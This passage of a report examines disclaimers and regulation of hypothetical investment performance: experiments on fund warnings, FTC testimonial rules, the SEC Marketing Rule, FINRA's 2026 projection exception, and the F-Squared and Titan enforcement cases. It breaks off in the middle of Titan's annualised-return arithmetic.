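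Participants favoured the fund with rising returns more strongly when the record was longer. On a nine-point scale, where 5 meant no preference, the average was 5.6 for four quarters and 7.0 for eleven. The warning made no significant difference to these preferences. Few participants overlooked it, since 81% of those shown the warning later recognised it in a list of statements, compared with 7% of those not shown it. The study was small and would usually have missed a true reduction of half a point, but larger experiments on the same wording, described below, also found no overall benefit.

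Disbelief does not explain the result either, because participants agreed with the warning (7.5 out of 9) more than with any other statement about fund performance. When asked what it meant, they most favored the reading that past performance is "a helpful but uncertain indicator" (7.0). The reading that it is "completely irrelevant" scored much lower (4.3). Their preferred reading is fair, since an indicator can be useful without guaranteeing the outcome, as a weather forecast is.

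### Blunter wording

In their second study, with 120 people, Johnson and colleagues tested a blunter warning. Its wording was that, according to scientific research, mutual funds "cannot perform any better than luck" and so their past performance "is irrelevant." The average likelihood of buying the fund was 6.6 out of 9 with the standard warning and 5.7 with the blunt one. With an extended version of the SEC's wording, which added that future performance may be lower or higher, the average was 6.4, not significantly different from the result with the standard warning.

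The researchers also moved the warnings from the bottom of the advertisement to the top. This did not affect how likely people were to buy, and fewer people later recognised the standard warning when it was at the top (48%) than at the bottom (71%). Mercer and colleagues had also found no benefit from the SEC's wording, however prominent it was. The CFTC's 2007 amendment changed the position of its statement but not the substance. That may help readers identify a simulated result, but these findings give little reason to expect it to change their behaviour.

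Three more studies tested how far the effect of blunt wording extends:

| Study | Participants | With the standard warning | With the blunt warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 people online, choosing between funds with eight and four quarters of results | Preferred the longer record | No significant preference |
| 4 | 86 university staff, about 91% of them in a retirement plan | Likelihood of buying 5.2 out of 9 | Likelihood of buying 4.3 out of 9 |
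| 5 | 200 people online, some of whom saw a third warning that index funds outperform managed funds | No better than the third warning | Less likely to buy than with either of the others |

The effects were weaker when participants had to commit money. In Study 3, those who saw the standard warning put an average of $604 of their $1,000 into the fund with the longer record, while those who saw the blunt warning put in $541. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance. In Study 4, the blunt warning did not significantly reduce people's willingness to move money out of their existing investments. The staff were also unsure whether to accept the warning's message. They answered 53 out of 100 on average when asked how far they would believe a certified adviser who called past performance irrelevant.

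In some of the studies, the blunt warning made a fund less attractive whether its record was short or long. Johnson and colleagues consider this a flaw, because an ideal warning would have the most effect on long records, which mislead people most. A supplementary study suggested that the warning may weaken as the record gets longer.

A regulator must also consider whether the blunt statement is true. It is close to true for mutual funds, since most research finds that managers do not keep beating the market. But it would be false for backtests in general, because the stock predictors that McLean and Pontiff studied kept part of their return even after publication. A rule that made every seller call its backtest irrelevant would force some of them to mislead clients by understating how informative the backtest is.

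### Telling investors what to look at instead

Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton (2021), in *Persistence is futile*, tested whether people would learn to ignore past performance if they could see the consequences of their choices. Across three experiments, 1,600 people chose between a cheap and an expensive simulated fund 60 times, each choice representing one month. Both funds earned the return on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, plus random noise and minus a fee. The cheap fund was therefore the better choice every month, and the previous month's winner had no advantage. Participants had to click to acknowledge any warning, which then stayed on the screen.

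Some participants saw no warning and others saw the standard one. In the second and third experiments, another group read that some people invest based on past performance, but that "funds with low fees have the highest future results." The researchers call this the social disclaimer because it invites comparison with other investors. The table shows how often each group chose the low-fee fund.

| Participants and funds | No warning | Standard warning | Social disclaimer |
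|---|---|---|---|
| 400 people who had invested in stocks, index funds | 86.4% | 83.5% | Not tested |
| 600 people who had invested in stocks, actively managed funds | 79.2% | 78.4% | 91.0% |
| 600 people who had never invested in stocks, index funds | 65.9% | 66.3% | 89.4% |

The standard warning had no significant overall effect in any of the experiments. But people with low financial literacy chose the expensive fund more often when they saw the warning. In the experiment with actively managed funds, the warning also strengthened the tendency to choose the previous month's best-performing fund. Experience helped only a little, raising the share of people who chose the cheap fund by about 5 to 10 percentage points over the 60 rounds.

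The social disclaimer raised the share by 12 percentage points among people who had invested before and by 23 among those who had not. It warns people off one number and also directs them to another, the fee. In this task, that nearly gave away the answer, since the fee was the only lasting difference between the funds.

The same sentence had less effect in a harder test. Newall and Parker (2019), in *Improved Mutual Fund Investment Choice Architecture*, had introduced it in an experiment with 1,003 people, who each chose one of four funds. The fund with the highest past return, 8% a year, charged the highest fee, 2%, while the cheapest fund charged 0.5% and had the lowest past return, 2%. The social disclaimer raised the share of people choosing the cheapest fund from 12.3% under the standard warning to 20.7%, and lowered the share choosing the fund with the highest past return from 43.1%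 to 28.4%. Nearly four in five people still passed over the cheapest fund, perhaps because an advertised return four times as high is hard to ignore. Advertised backtests pose the same difficulty, because sellers tend to pick the impressive ones.

Newall and Parker also tried two other short messages. One said fees were the single most important factor in a fund's performance, and 17.9% of those who saw it chose the cheapest fund. The other said fees were a permanent loss of wealth, and it had no significant effect. The wording evidently matters even when the advice is similar.

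Advice of this kind requires a better number to point to. For mutual funds, that number is the fee, which investors know in advance and which reduces returns every year. Backtests have a partial equivalent in volatility, which the Quantopian backtests predicted far better than they predicted Sharpe ratios. A notice could reasonably tell readers to use a backtest as a guide to risk and give less weight to its returns.

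The two experiments had conflicting results on whether financially literate people are less prone to chasing past returns. Newall and Parker found that financially literate people were more likely to chase them, while Weiss-Cohen and colleagues found that literate people with investment experience chased them less. The tasks differed, since a high fee came with a high past return in the first but not in the second. The results still cast doubt on any rule that relies on a client's general knowledge of finance to protect them from a misleading record.

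Standard warnings appear to work no better outside finance. *Evidence on the effects of mandatory disclaimers in advertising* (Green and Armstrong, 2012) reviewed 18 experiments on government-mandated messages. In the 15 that measured perceptions, attitudes or decisions, the messages were ineffective or harmful.

Several of these researchers have concluded that regulators should consider restricting the numbers themselves. In *Mutual Fund Performance Advertising*, Palmiter and Taha (2012) call for at least a stronger warning and suggest that the SEC consider restoring an earlier ban on advertising fund performance. In comments to FA Magazine, Taha asked why the data should be permitted at all if a good disclosure is one that makes people disregard them. This argument is weaker for backtests, which often give investors some information, than for data that give them almost none.

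### From fund returns to simulated results

None of these experiments tested the CFTC's statement or the NFA's. They measured how people respond to a fund's past returns, which participants could take to be real, or at least realistic. The fund warning mostly repeated what participants already believed, whereas a customer who reads that an advertised return "does not represent actual trading" may be learning something new. The CFTC's statement could therefore work better, but it could also work worse, because it has about 100 words instead of seven and readers have to know what liquidity is to follow it.

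Most participants were lay people who took part online for small payments. In the experiments by Weiss-Cohen and colleagues, choosing the cheap fund every time instead of the expensive one was worth only 30 to 50 cents on average. People who trade futures may be more careful with their own money, or more attracted by high returns. Johnson and colleagues cite studies of the real market which find that advertisements bring money into the advertised funds despite the warning. Those studies cannot show how much more would have come in without it.

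These experiments did not put a caveat next to a benchmark score or an AI model's answer either. The results on how readers interpret caveats seem most likely to carry over, because they depend on ordinary language. If a developer writes that a score "may not reflect performance in actual use," readers can again conclude that the score is helpful but uncertain. That conclusion would be correct for many benchmarks, but readers still wouldn't know how much to discount the score.

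### The number of funds behind an advertisement

*Selling the Outlier* (Taha 2015) describes experiments by Jonathan Koehler and Molly Mercer that bear more closely on the problem of selection. Fund companies mostly advertise their best-performing funds. In a sample of magazine advertisements, the median advertised fund had the best five-year record of all the company's funds with the same objective.

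In the first experiment, participants saw an advertisement for two successful funds from a fictional company. Some read that the company ran only those two funds, and others read nothing about how many it ran. The two groups thought equally well of the company and were equally willing to invest in its next fund. Those who didn't know how many funds there were had, in effect, assumed that none had failed.

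The second experiment used an advertisement for two growth funds from Fidelity, a large fund company. Some participants also read that Fidelity ran 30 growth funds. They expected less of a new Fidelity fund than people who saw only the advertisement, and were less willing to invest in it. All but one participant agreed that Fidelity probably advertises funds with better-than-average records. People knew about this selection, but they allowed for it properly only when they were told how many funds Fidelity ran.

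The number of funds in this experiment plays the same role as the number of trials in Bailey and López de Prado's deflated Sharpe ratio. Seeing the number made Koehler and Mercer's participants more cautious, even though they had no formula. Neither the CFTC's statement nor the NFA's includes the number of trials. A seller could also understate that number more easily than the number of funds, because outsiders can count a company's public funds but not its discarded backtests.

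### "Results not typical"

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising across most of the US economy, once relied on a disclaimer to address a similar problem. Advertisements for diets and business schemes often feature a customer with an exceptional result. The FTC's guides let advertisers use such testimonials safely if they added a disclaimer such as "results not typical." The FTC abolished this safe harbour in October 2009.

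An advertiser whose testimonial reports unusual results must now generally disclose the result customers can usually expect, and must have adequate evidence for that figure. The FTC wrote that it was "skeptical that most disclaimers of typicality will be effective in preventing deception." Taha notes that the FTC did not rule out that a clear and informative disclaimer might work.

The FTC had commissioned two studies from the researchers Manoj Hastak and Michael Mazis. In the first, from 2003, participants read a letter promoting a dietary supplement, with or without testimonials. The share who believed that the supplement would reduce breathing problems in at least about half of users was 12% without testimonials and 71% with them. For pain, the share rose from 12% to 79%. The letter itself named no particular illness, which probably made the testimonials more influential.

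The second study, from 2004, used several kinds of advertisement. When people in a weight-loss advertisement claimed to have lost 24 to 36 pounds, 58% of participants thought the advertisement conveyed that new users could expect to lose at least 24 pounds. When the claims were 48 to 72 pounds, 69% thought it conveyed a loss of at least 48, but only 39% personally believed that new users could expect to lose even 40. Readers discounted the larger claims, but many did not discount them enough. Testimonials in an advertisement for a business opportunity claimed monthly incomes of $2,200 to $2,600, and 39% of participants believed that someone starting the business could expect at least $2,000 a month.

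These figures measure the impression that testimonials create but do not, by themselves, show how much of it a disclaimer removes. They do explain why the FTC preferred to require the typical result, which readers can compare with the result in the testimonial. The equivalent for a backtest might be the median result of all the versions the seller tried, or the average drop from backtest to live trading in the seller's earlier products. A seller could state either figure only if it had kept records of its failures.

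In 2012, the FTC went further in settlements with five companies that sold replacement windows. One advertisement quoted a customer whose heating and cooling bills had fallen by half. The companies agreed not to claim a particular saving, even through a testimonial, unless they had scientific evidence that "all or almost all" customers were likely to achieve it. Taha finds this too strict because it would rule out a testimonial from a typical customer if a substantial share of customers did worse.

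The CFTC has kept the approach that the FTC abandoned. Its 2007 amendments also let futures advisors use a testimonial if the advertisement prominently discloses that it may not be representative of other clients' experience and does not guarantee future success. One commenter asked why the CFTC had not banned testimonials, as the SEC did at the time for investment advisers. In the Federal Register, the CFTC replied that the problems its staff had observed did not justify a ban. The disclaimer was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026.

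## SEC and FINRA limits on showing hypothetical results

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees investment advisers, who manage or advise on other people's investments for a fee. An investment adviser may explain a simulated result in its own words but must limit who sees it, whereas the CFTC's rule lets a futures advisor show one to anyone if the prescribed warning appears beside it.

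The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates brokers, who buy and sell securities for customers. It is a self-regulatory body, and its rules need the SEC's approval. FINRA long banned brokers from projecting performance in most circumstances, even to professional investors. In October 2026, the SEC approved an exception modelled on its own rule for advisers.

The advisers' rule is Rule 206(4)-1, known as the Marketing Rule. The SEC adopted it in December 2020 to replace a 1961 advertising rule and a 1979 rule on paid referrals, and it took effect in May 2021. It does not cover advertisements for mutual funds.

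### What counts as hypothetical performance

In the release accompanying the rule, the SEC (2021) defined hypothetical performance as results "not actually achieved by any portfolio of the investment adviser." The definition includes backtests and the results of model portfolios, which an adviser tracks without investing clients' money in them. It also includes targets (returns the adviser aims for) and projections (estimates of future returns, often based on past data).

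Some commenters objected to including model portfolios in the definition of hypothetical performance, because an adviser may run one in real time, without hindsight. Most of those who discussed targets said that a target describes how aggressively the adviser will manage a strategy and isn't a prediction. The SEC kept both in the definition. It reasoned that nobody has enough money at stake in a model portfolio, and that readers of an advertisement can't always tell a target from a projection. But it allowed advisers to disclose less where a result is less likely to mislead. For example, an adviser that used no criteria or assumptions to set a target could just say so.

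The SEC first proposed to treat a result as hypothetical unless a client's portfolio had achieved it. The final definition drops the reference to clients, so an adviser's record with its own money now counts as actual performance. Because an adviser could put a token sum into a strategy and advertise the result as real, the SEC warned advisers not to invest "a nominal amount" to avoid the hypothetical label. It set no minimum, but advisers must invest enough to show that they are not evading the rule, or otherwise be able to show that they reasonably intend to offer the strategy to investors.

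An adviser who trades with real money can't use hindsight to design the trades, but can still choose which results to advertise. If an adviser ran 20 worthless strategies for a year with its own money, the best live result would have an expected Sharpe ratio of about 1.9, by the formula of Bailey and colleagues. The expected ratio is the same whether each portfolio holds $1,000 or $1 million. To stop the adviser from advertising only the best result, the SEC would have to rely on the Marketing Rule's general provisions against cherry-picking.

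### Why the SEC distrusts these results

An adviser runs a backtest after the period has ended, so it can use hindsight to improve the decisions it takes credit for. The SEC described how an adviser can keep changing a strategy's settings and assumptions until the results look attractive, then present them as evidence of how the strategy would have performed. It also noted that a computer can generate "hundreds or thousands of potential model portfolios," which gives the adviser an incentive to advertise only the best.

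Another concern is that nobody loses money when a simulated investment goes wrong. Even advisers with only one model portfolio can take risks with it that they would not take with clients' savings. For targets and projections, the SEC was more worried about unrealistic assumptions, such as decades of uninterrupted growth in three or four industries.

The Quantopian study supports the concern about repeated attempts, because the shortfall after a backtest was larger when the author had run more backtests. The effect of having no money at risk is harder to measure, because a simulated portfolio also avoids trading costs and withdrawals. A gap between simulated and live results therefore does not show how much the manager's behaviour contributed.

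One commenter wanted the SEC to ban hypothetical performance from advertisements. The SEC declined because such results can show how an adviser's process might work in different market conditions and can help investors assess a strategy that is too new to have clients. Some investors also compare an adviser's return targets with their own. The SEC instead allowed hypothetical performance under three conditions, which concern the audience, the method and the risks.

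### Matching the result to its audience

An adviser that shows hypothetical results must adopt and follow written policies reasonably designed to make them relevant to the audience's "likely financial situation" and investment goals. The SEC intends this requirement to limit such results to investors with the resources to analyse them independently and the expertise to understand their risks.

An adviser can assess types of investors rather than investigate every recipient. It can group investors by net worth, investing experience, previous investments with the firm or a legal category such as "qualified purchaser," which for an individual means owning at least $5 million in investments. If one type of investor routinely asks for backtests, the adviser may reasonably conclude that backtests are relevant to that type. A new firm can use questionnaires, conversations with potential investors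 or academic research. The policies should also explain how the firm will keep the advertisement from reaching other people.

The SEC concluded that advisers generally could not show hypothetical performance to "a mass audience" or in advertisements meant to circulate widely. An adviser that publishes a backtest in a newspaper cannot form any expectation about the readers' finances or goals, so it cannot meet the condition.

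Some commenters wanted to restrict hypothetical performance to a defined class of non-retail investors, while others preferred to let advisers judge each case. One said the proposed standard was so high that no adviser could meet it for retail investors, and several called it too subjective. The SEC responded by adding the word "likely" to the standard and by referring to an intended audience instead of each person who receives the advertisement. It also dropped its plan for separate retail and non-retail rules. An adviser can therefore show a backtest to a retail investor if its policies give good reason to think the result is relevant to investors of that type.

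An audience condition doesn't depend on lay readers heeding a caveat, a considerable advantage given how poorly the standard fund warning performed in experiments. But it relies on advisers to identify people who will judge the result well. Wealth is an imperfect sign of that ability, and Newall and Parker found that financially literate people were more likely to chase past returns. The CFTC had similar doubts when it refused to exempt wealthy and professional clients from its warning. The SEC's rule partly meets that objection by requiring an explanation even for expert audiences.

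### What the adviser must explain

The second condition requires the adviser to provide enough information for the audience to understand the criteria and assumptions behind the result. Several commenters feared that they would have to reveal trade secrets. The SEC replied that a general description of the method would be enough and that readers need not be able to reproduce the calculation. Others objected that they would have to speculate about how likely future events were. The SEC answered that hypothetical performance is speculative by nature, so the adviser should disclose the assumptions it made about the future.

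The third condition requires the adviser to give enough information about the risks and limitations of relying on the result. This includes any known reason why actual performance might differ, such as a simulation that leaves out deposits and withdrawals. For investors in private funds, the adviser may instead offer to provide this information promptly.

One of the SEC's examples of relevant information is that the adviser "generated dozens of other, varying performance results" under different assumptions. This is more specific than the futures warnings but still not enough for an expert. A reader who knows the number of trials can work out how good a result to expect from luck alone, but "dozens" could mean 24 or 90. The deflated Sharpe ratio also requires the spread of results across the trials, which the SEC did not mention.

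A commenter asked the SEC to specify which disclosures must accompany a backtest. The SEC declined to prescribe exact wording, in keeping with its "principles-based approach." This lets an adviser describe the faults of a particular backtest, which the CFTC's fixed text cannot do. But the adviser has little commercial reason to be blunt, and investors may find it hard to compare differently worded explanations. An SEC examiner must also decide whether each explanation was sufficient, whereas anyone can check whether a futures advisor printed the CFTC's statement.

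The Marketing Rule's seven general prohibitions include bans on untrue statements, material claims that the adviser cannot substantiate, and descriptions of benefits without a fair account of the risks. For example, the SEC would treat an advertisement as untrue if the backtest used rules materially different from those the adviser described. An adviser that shows returns before fees must also show them after fees.

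The SEC's staff have since interpreted the rule in frequently asked questions, which they updated in January 2026. In comments summarised by FINRA lawyer Savage (2026), the law firm Simpson Thacher noted that this guidance lets advisers show some portfolio characteristics, such as returns by sector or region, before fees without also showing them after fees. The firm added that the guidance suggests such figures are not necessarily "performance".

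### Requests, conversations and interactive tools

The three conditions apply only to advertisements. An adviser doesn't have to meet them when it sends a backtest one-on-one to an investor who asked for it without prompting, shows hypothetical performance one-on-one to an investor in a private fund, or mentions it in a live, unscripted conversation. Some commenters wanted to exempt all one-on-one communications, but the SEC thought the risk of misleading people was too great.

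The exemption for unsolicited requests assumes that someone who asks for a backtest knows what it is. That is plausible for a pension fund analyst, but a retail investor might ask only because a friend mentioned high returns. The Advisers Act's ban on fraud would still protect that investor, but the adviser would not have to consider whether the backtest was suitable for them.

The SEC also excluded interactive analysis tools from its limits on hypothetical performance. One example is a retirement calculator that simulates how long savings might last. To qualify, the tool must use information that the investor enters or gives to the adviser to enter. The adviser must describe the tool's method, limitations and main assumptions, explain that results may vary, disclose whether the tool favours certain investments and state that the outcomes are hypothetical. The SEC considered these tools less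 risky than model portfolios because they typically show various outcomes for the investor's own situation. An advertised projection can rest on the same assumptions as a calculator, but the seller chooses which projection to advertise, while the investor supplies some of the calculator's inputs.

### FINRA's ban and the attempts to relax it

FINRA's Rule 2210 prohibits brokers from predicting or projecting performance, implying that past performance will recur, or making exaggerated forecasts. In the SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026), FINRA says the ban protects investors who may not understand the limits of a projection.

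The ban had several exceptions before 2026. Brokers could illustrate a mathematical principle, such as with a calculator showing how savings would grow at an assumed rate of return. They could offer interactive tools like those described in the Marketing Rule, since the SEC borrowed its definition of these tools from FINRA. They could also publish a price target for a stock or bond in a research report, if the target had a reasonable basis and the report disclosed the valuation method and the risks. Projections for options and security futures had separate conditions.

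These exceptions left an odd gap, according to the investor newsletter *The SEC Just Let Brokers Put a Target Return in Writing* (Gayed, 2026). An analyst could write that a stock was worth $140, but a broker usually could not write that a strategy aimed to earn 8% a year. Brokers also faced tighter limits than advisers. About 410 firms were registered as both at the end of 2024, and they could send an advisory client a projection that they could not send a brokerage customer.

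FINRA first suggested a further exception in 2017, for customised planning illustrations that projected the performance of a strategy but not of a single security. It received 23 comments, 21 of them in favour. In November 2023, after the SEC had adopted the Marketing Rule, FINRA filed a proposal that covered single securities but would have limited the projections to institutions and certain investors in private offerings, mainly qualified purchasers.

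The SEC's staff approved that proposal on 19 July 2024 under authority delegated by the commissioners. A week later, the Commission put the approval on hold to review it. The proposal was still on hold when FINRA filed a broader version on 10 February 2026. The SEC opened formal proceedings on the new version in May, and FINRA amended the text on 30 June. The public could comment on the amendment until 28 July, as *FINRA Amends Its Proposal to Allow Projected Performance in Communications* (2026) reports.

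### What the 2026 versions left out

| | November 2023 proposal | February 2026 proposal | Text after the June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Institutions and certain investors in private offerings | Any audience to which the broker's policies match the projection | Same as in February |
| Prominent statement that the figure is hypothetical and not guaranteed | Required | Not required | Not required |
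| Projections based on backtests | Banned | No express ban | No express ban |
| Reasonable basis for the assumptions | Required | Required | No express requirement |
| Statement of whether the figure is net of fees | Required | Required | No express requirement |
| Reasons why actual results might differ | Required | Required | No express requirement |
| Records | Evidence supporting the assumptions | Evidence supporting the assumptions | Information on the projection's source |

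The 2023 version also banned projections based on the performance of a portfolio created solely to establish a track record. The 2026 text has no such ban, although the SEC worried about much the same practice when it warned advisers against token investments.

In the SEC notice, FINRA defended each deletion by pointing to safeguards elsewhere in the February proposal. It called the prominent statement unnecessary because brokers would have to explain the limits of a projection, including why actual performance might differ. It dropped the ban on using backtests but reminded brokers that they must have a reasonable basis for their assumptions, make appropriate disclosures and keep the presentation fair and balanced. In a footnote to that passage, FINRA cited the paper by Bailey and colleagues on backtest overfitting and a study in which backtests of indexes did not reliably predict the performance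 of funds that later tracked them.

The June amendment removed two of those safeguards as express requirements. Brokers still have to explain a projection's risks and limitations, but the text no longer specifies that they must give reasons why actual results might differ. It also omits the reasonable-basis requirement. In February, FINRA had called that requirement "foundational" and written that without it, projections could rest on "guesswork, invalid presumptions, and misleading reasoning."

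Trade groups asked FINRA to go further and let brokers show backtests and model performance as advisers can. They argued that a new strategy has no live record to show, and that customers of brokers and advisers should receive the same information about the same product. One group said FINRA was relying on dated studies and that researchers had since developed better ways to validate backtests. That is true, but methods such as the deflated Sharpe ratio use the number of trials, which FINRA's text does not expressly require brokers to record. Savage replied for FINRA that the request was beyond the scope of the filing, without taking a position on its merits.

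The new exception therefore lets a broker project that a strategy will earn 8% a year, partly on the strength of a backtest, but not show the backtest itself. This seems backwards, since a prediction is a stronger claim than a calculation about past prices. The restriction has some justification, because a chart of simulated gains can look like the record of a real account, whereas most people recognise a projection as a forecast. But without the backtest, a customer has less evidence for judging whether the forecast is realistic.

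### The arguments over the new exception

FINRA mainly argued that sophisticated investors ask for projections and can get them elsewhere. Advisers may provide them, and companies that sell securities directly to investors often do. FINRA argued that its ban encouraged companies to avoid brokers, which left investors without the protection of its rules. In a sample of nearly 280,000 private offerings from 2013 to 2022, brokers took part in only 5% to 10% each year. The ban may not be the reason, though, since a company can also save a broker's fee by selling directly.

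The Investment Company Institute, the fund companies' trade association, argued that with appropriate safeguards, hypothetical performance can also help ordinary savers understand volatility, asset allocation and compound returns. *ICI Backs FINRA Proposal Permitting Projections in Marketing to Retail Investors* adds that the institute had goals such as retirement in mind. Interactive tools and calculators already served some of these purposes under the old rule.

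The North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA), which represents state and provincial regulators, opposed the proposal unless it added stronger protections. According to Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance, Targeted Returns*, NASAA wanted brokers' policies to ensure that retail investors who receive projections "have the financial expertise and resources" to understand them. It also wanted brokers to give retail investors projections only when recommending a transaction or strategy, because brokers must then act in the customer's best interest.

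NASAA had noticed a gap in the text. FINRA says it intends projections to go only to investors with the necessary expertise and resources, but FINRA's rule requires only that they be relevant to the audience's likely finances and objectives. The Marketing Rule has the same gap. North Capital, a brokerage firm, told FINRA that the standard was unclear because a return objective is always relevant to an investor. FINRA had written in February that an interest in high returns would not be enough, but that explanation is not in its rule either. Savage rejected both of NASAA's requests, replying that the existing standards and the new conditions would protect retail customers even when a broker made no recommendation.

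The deleted reasonable-basis requirement caused the sharpest dispute. Trade groups had called it redundant and burdensome, particularly when a broker passes on a fund company's projection without having the underlying data. Savage agreed it was unnecessary. Rule 2210 already requires a "sound basis for evaluating the facts" and bans unwarranted forecasts, and FINRA could not think of a projection that would meet those standards without a reasonable basis.

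PIABA (2026), an association of lawyers who represent investors, answered that keeping the requirement would add no burden for brokers if it was redundant, and that brokers ought to bear any burden it added beyond the general standards. PIABA also noted that Rule 2210 expressly requires a reasonable basis for price targets and recommendations, even though the general standards apply to those too. It was also concerned that if a projection fails and the broker has kept no evidence for the assumptions, neither regulators nor investors can test whether the projection was reasonable.

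PIABA has the stronger argument, because FINRA's own guidance suggests that the requirement was not redundant. In February, FINRA expected a broker that used another firm's model to obtain enough information to form a reasonable basis for its assumptions, and to keep written evidence. A broker that suspected the model was unsound could not use it unless it satisfied itself that the model was sound. By June, FINRA no longer generally expected brokers to verify all of a third party's assumptions. They would have to evaluate the source, assess whether the available information supported the projection, and check that the presentation met the general standards. An inspector could learn from a record of the source who produced an 8% projection without learning how they arrived at it or how many others they discarded.

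Deleting the fee statement could also mislead customers. At 8% a year, $100,000 grows to about $216,000 in ten years. If fees reduce the return to 6%, it grows to about $179,000. Gayed, who supported much of the change, would have kept this requirement because a target before fees and a target after fees are "different promises." FINRA says its general standards may require different disclosures in different cases, so a broker that hides a large fee could still violate them.

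### The SEC's decision

The SEC approved the amended text on 15 October 2026. According to Gayed, the SEC told critics that the general standards and the new recordkeeping duty together effectively require brokers to substantiate their projections. Brokers still generally cannot send projections to a mass audience, and FINRA expects the change to mainly affect institutions and other sophisticated investors.

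One securities lawyer said the conditions match those of the Marketing Rule nearly word for word (Almazora, 2026, *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*). Firms registered as both brokers and advisers can reuse the audience policies they wrote for their advisory business. The SEC fined five advisers in 2024 for advertising hypothetical performance without such policies. However, the SEC stated in its approval that disclosures that satisfy the Marketing Rule will not automatically satisfy Rule 2210. FINRA had said it would announce the start date in a separate notice, and brokers were still preparing for the change in late October.

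## Enforcement against F-Squared and Titan

F-Squared Investments, a Massachusetts investment adviser, passed off a backtest as the record of real accounts and in 2014 agreed to pay the SEC $35 million. Titan Global Capital Management advertised a hypothetical return of up to 2,700% a year. The figure followed from Titan's arithmetic, but Titan left out most of what a client needed to interpret it, and in 2023 it agreed to pay about $1 million.

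### AlphaSector's seven-year record

F-Squared began marketing a strategy called AlphaSector in autumn 2008. The strategy used nine exchange-traded funds (ETFs), each covering one US industry. It held equal amounts of every fund with a rising price trend, with no more than 25% of the portfolio in any one, and put the rest in short-term government debt.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of F-Squared Investments, Inc.* (2014), F-Squared told clients that this strategy had guided real money since April 2001 and had easily beaten the S&P 500. From late 2009 it also advertised the returns as "not backtested."

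In fact, no client money was invested in the strategy in those years. F-Squared's chief executive, Howard Present, got the historical signals in 2008 from a private wealth adviser's intern, who had been 14 in 2001. The intern sent three sets, and Present had an employee join them end to end. Signals from a 61-week average of prices covered 2001 to mid-2006, signals from a 41-week average ran to mid-2008, and the intern's own algorithm supplied the last few months. F-Squared then tested several ways of turning the signals into a portfolio before settling on its rules, so it could have picked a flattering version, although the SEC's charges did not depend on this.

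The employee also applied every signal one week too early. Suppose a fund ends one week at 100 and the next at 92, and the fall turns its trend negative. An investor who follows the signal can sell only at 92, because the signal does not exist until the price has fallen. F-Squared calculated returns as if the investor had sold at 100. The table shows how this error changed the calculated growth of $100,000 invested from 1 April 2001 to 24 August 2008.

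| Calculation | Final value | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaSector as advertised | $235,000 | 135% | 12.2% |
| AlphaSector with signals applied on time | $138,000 | 38% | 4.5% |
| S&P 500 | $128,000 | 28% | 3.4% |

The error produced $97,000 of AlphaSector's $107,000 lead over the index, or about 91%. The SEC (2014) described the results as inflated by "approximately 350 percent," loosely meaning that the advertised gain was about three and a half times the correct one.

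The employee noticed the mistake by late September 2008 and alerted Present, but F-Squared kept advertising the figures for five years. In 2012, a lawyer the firm hired for a mock audit recommended that it make sure it had records to support its early performance. Present asked for them and got none. In July 2013, the company that supplied the signals told Present it could not reproduce the results, and F-Squared removed the track record from its website that September.

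The sentence in F-Squared's advertisements that said the returns were "not backtested" also called them "theoretical," because nobody can invest directly in an index. That caveat was true, but it may have made the lie more believable by suggesting that the record differed from real accounts only by a technicality. A prescribed warning like the CFTC's would not have solved this problem, because F-Squared would have had to admit that the returns were simulated to print it.

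### The money that followed the claim

By June 2014, about $28.5 billion followed AlphaSector indexes, which made AlphaSector the largest active ETF strategy on the market. The SEC charged F-Squared under the Advisers Act's general bans on fraud, as well as an older rule against misleading advertisements and the duty to keep records supporting advertised performance. F-Squared admitted wrongdoing and agreed to give up $30 million in profits and pay a $5 million penalty.

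Nobody can say how much of the $28.5 billion the false record attracted, because AlphaSector also had a real record from October 2008 onwards. The judge in the SEC's separate case against Present thought the connection was strong. In an order following a jury verdict against Present (Sorokin, 2018, *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Present*), the judge noted that Present had promoted the strategy's supposed "airbag" in earlier downturns to investors who had just lived through the financial crisis. Later clients asked Present to confirm that the early results were genuine. But the legal test favoured the SEC, which had to show only a reasonable approximation of the profits the false statements had caused, with any doubt counting against Present.

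Present called the violation "victimless" because of AlphaSector's live performance. Sorokin accepted that the product was not a sham but held that Present had exposed especially cautious investors to a risk of substantial loss by selling them an untested strategy as a tested one. According to the SEC's *Court Orders Former F-Squared CEO to Pay Over $13 Million* (2018), the court ordered Present to pay about $13.8 million: $10.8 million in profits, $1.4 million in interest and a $1.6 million penalty. An appeals court dismissed his appeal in January 2019.

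### Advisers that repeated the figures

Many investors learned of AlphaSector through other firms. Virtus Investment Advisers hired F-Squared to help run some of its mutual funds and advertised F-Squared's false record unchanged. Virtus was initially sceptical of the "live" record but did not investigate properly. While it used the advertisements, its AlphaSector funds grew from $191 million at the end of 2009 to about $11.5 billion by 2013, according to the SEC's *Mutual Fund Adviser Advertised False Performance Claims* (2015). Virtus agreed to pay $16.5 million, of which $2 million was a penalty and the rest was profits and interest.

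In August 2016, 13 more advisers agreed to pay a combined $2.2 million for repeating F-Squared's claims. AssetMark paid $500,000, five firms $200,000 each and seven $100,000 each, based on the fees each had earned from AlphaSector. The SEC found that the firms had negligently relied on F-Squared without obtaining enough documents to support the figures, but it did not accuse them of knowing that the record was false (*Investment Advisers Paying Penalties for Advertising False Performance Claims*, 2016). Its enforcement director, Andrew Ceresney, said that an adviser who echoes another firm's performance claims "must verify the information first."

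An adviser could have exposed the main lie fairly easily by asking for account statements from 2001 to 2008, because F-Squared had none. Finding the one-week error would have taken more work, because the adviser would have needed the dated signals and the fund prices. FINRA's 2026 guidance sets a lower standard for brokers who pass on another firm's projections.

### Titan's three weeks

Titan offered investments through a mobile app, mainly to retail investors, who could open an account with $100. It launched a cryptocurrency strategy, Titan Crypto, on 10 August 2021 and advertised "annualized" results as high as 2,700%. The case against Titan was the SEC's first under the Marketing Rule (SEC, 2023).

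The 2,700% came from a hypothetical account that gained 21% between 10 and 31 August. To annualise a return, an analyst assumes that it repeats for a full year, with each period's gain added to the sum invested in the next. A year contains 365/21, or about 17.4, periods of three weeks, so each dollar would grow to

$$1.21^{365/21} \approx 27.5$$

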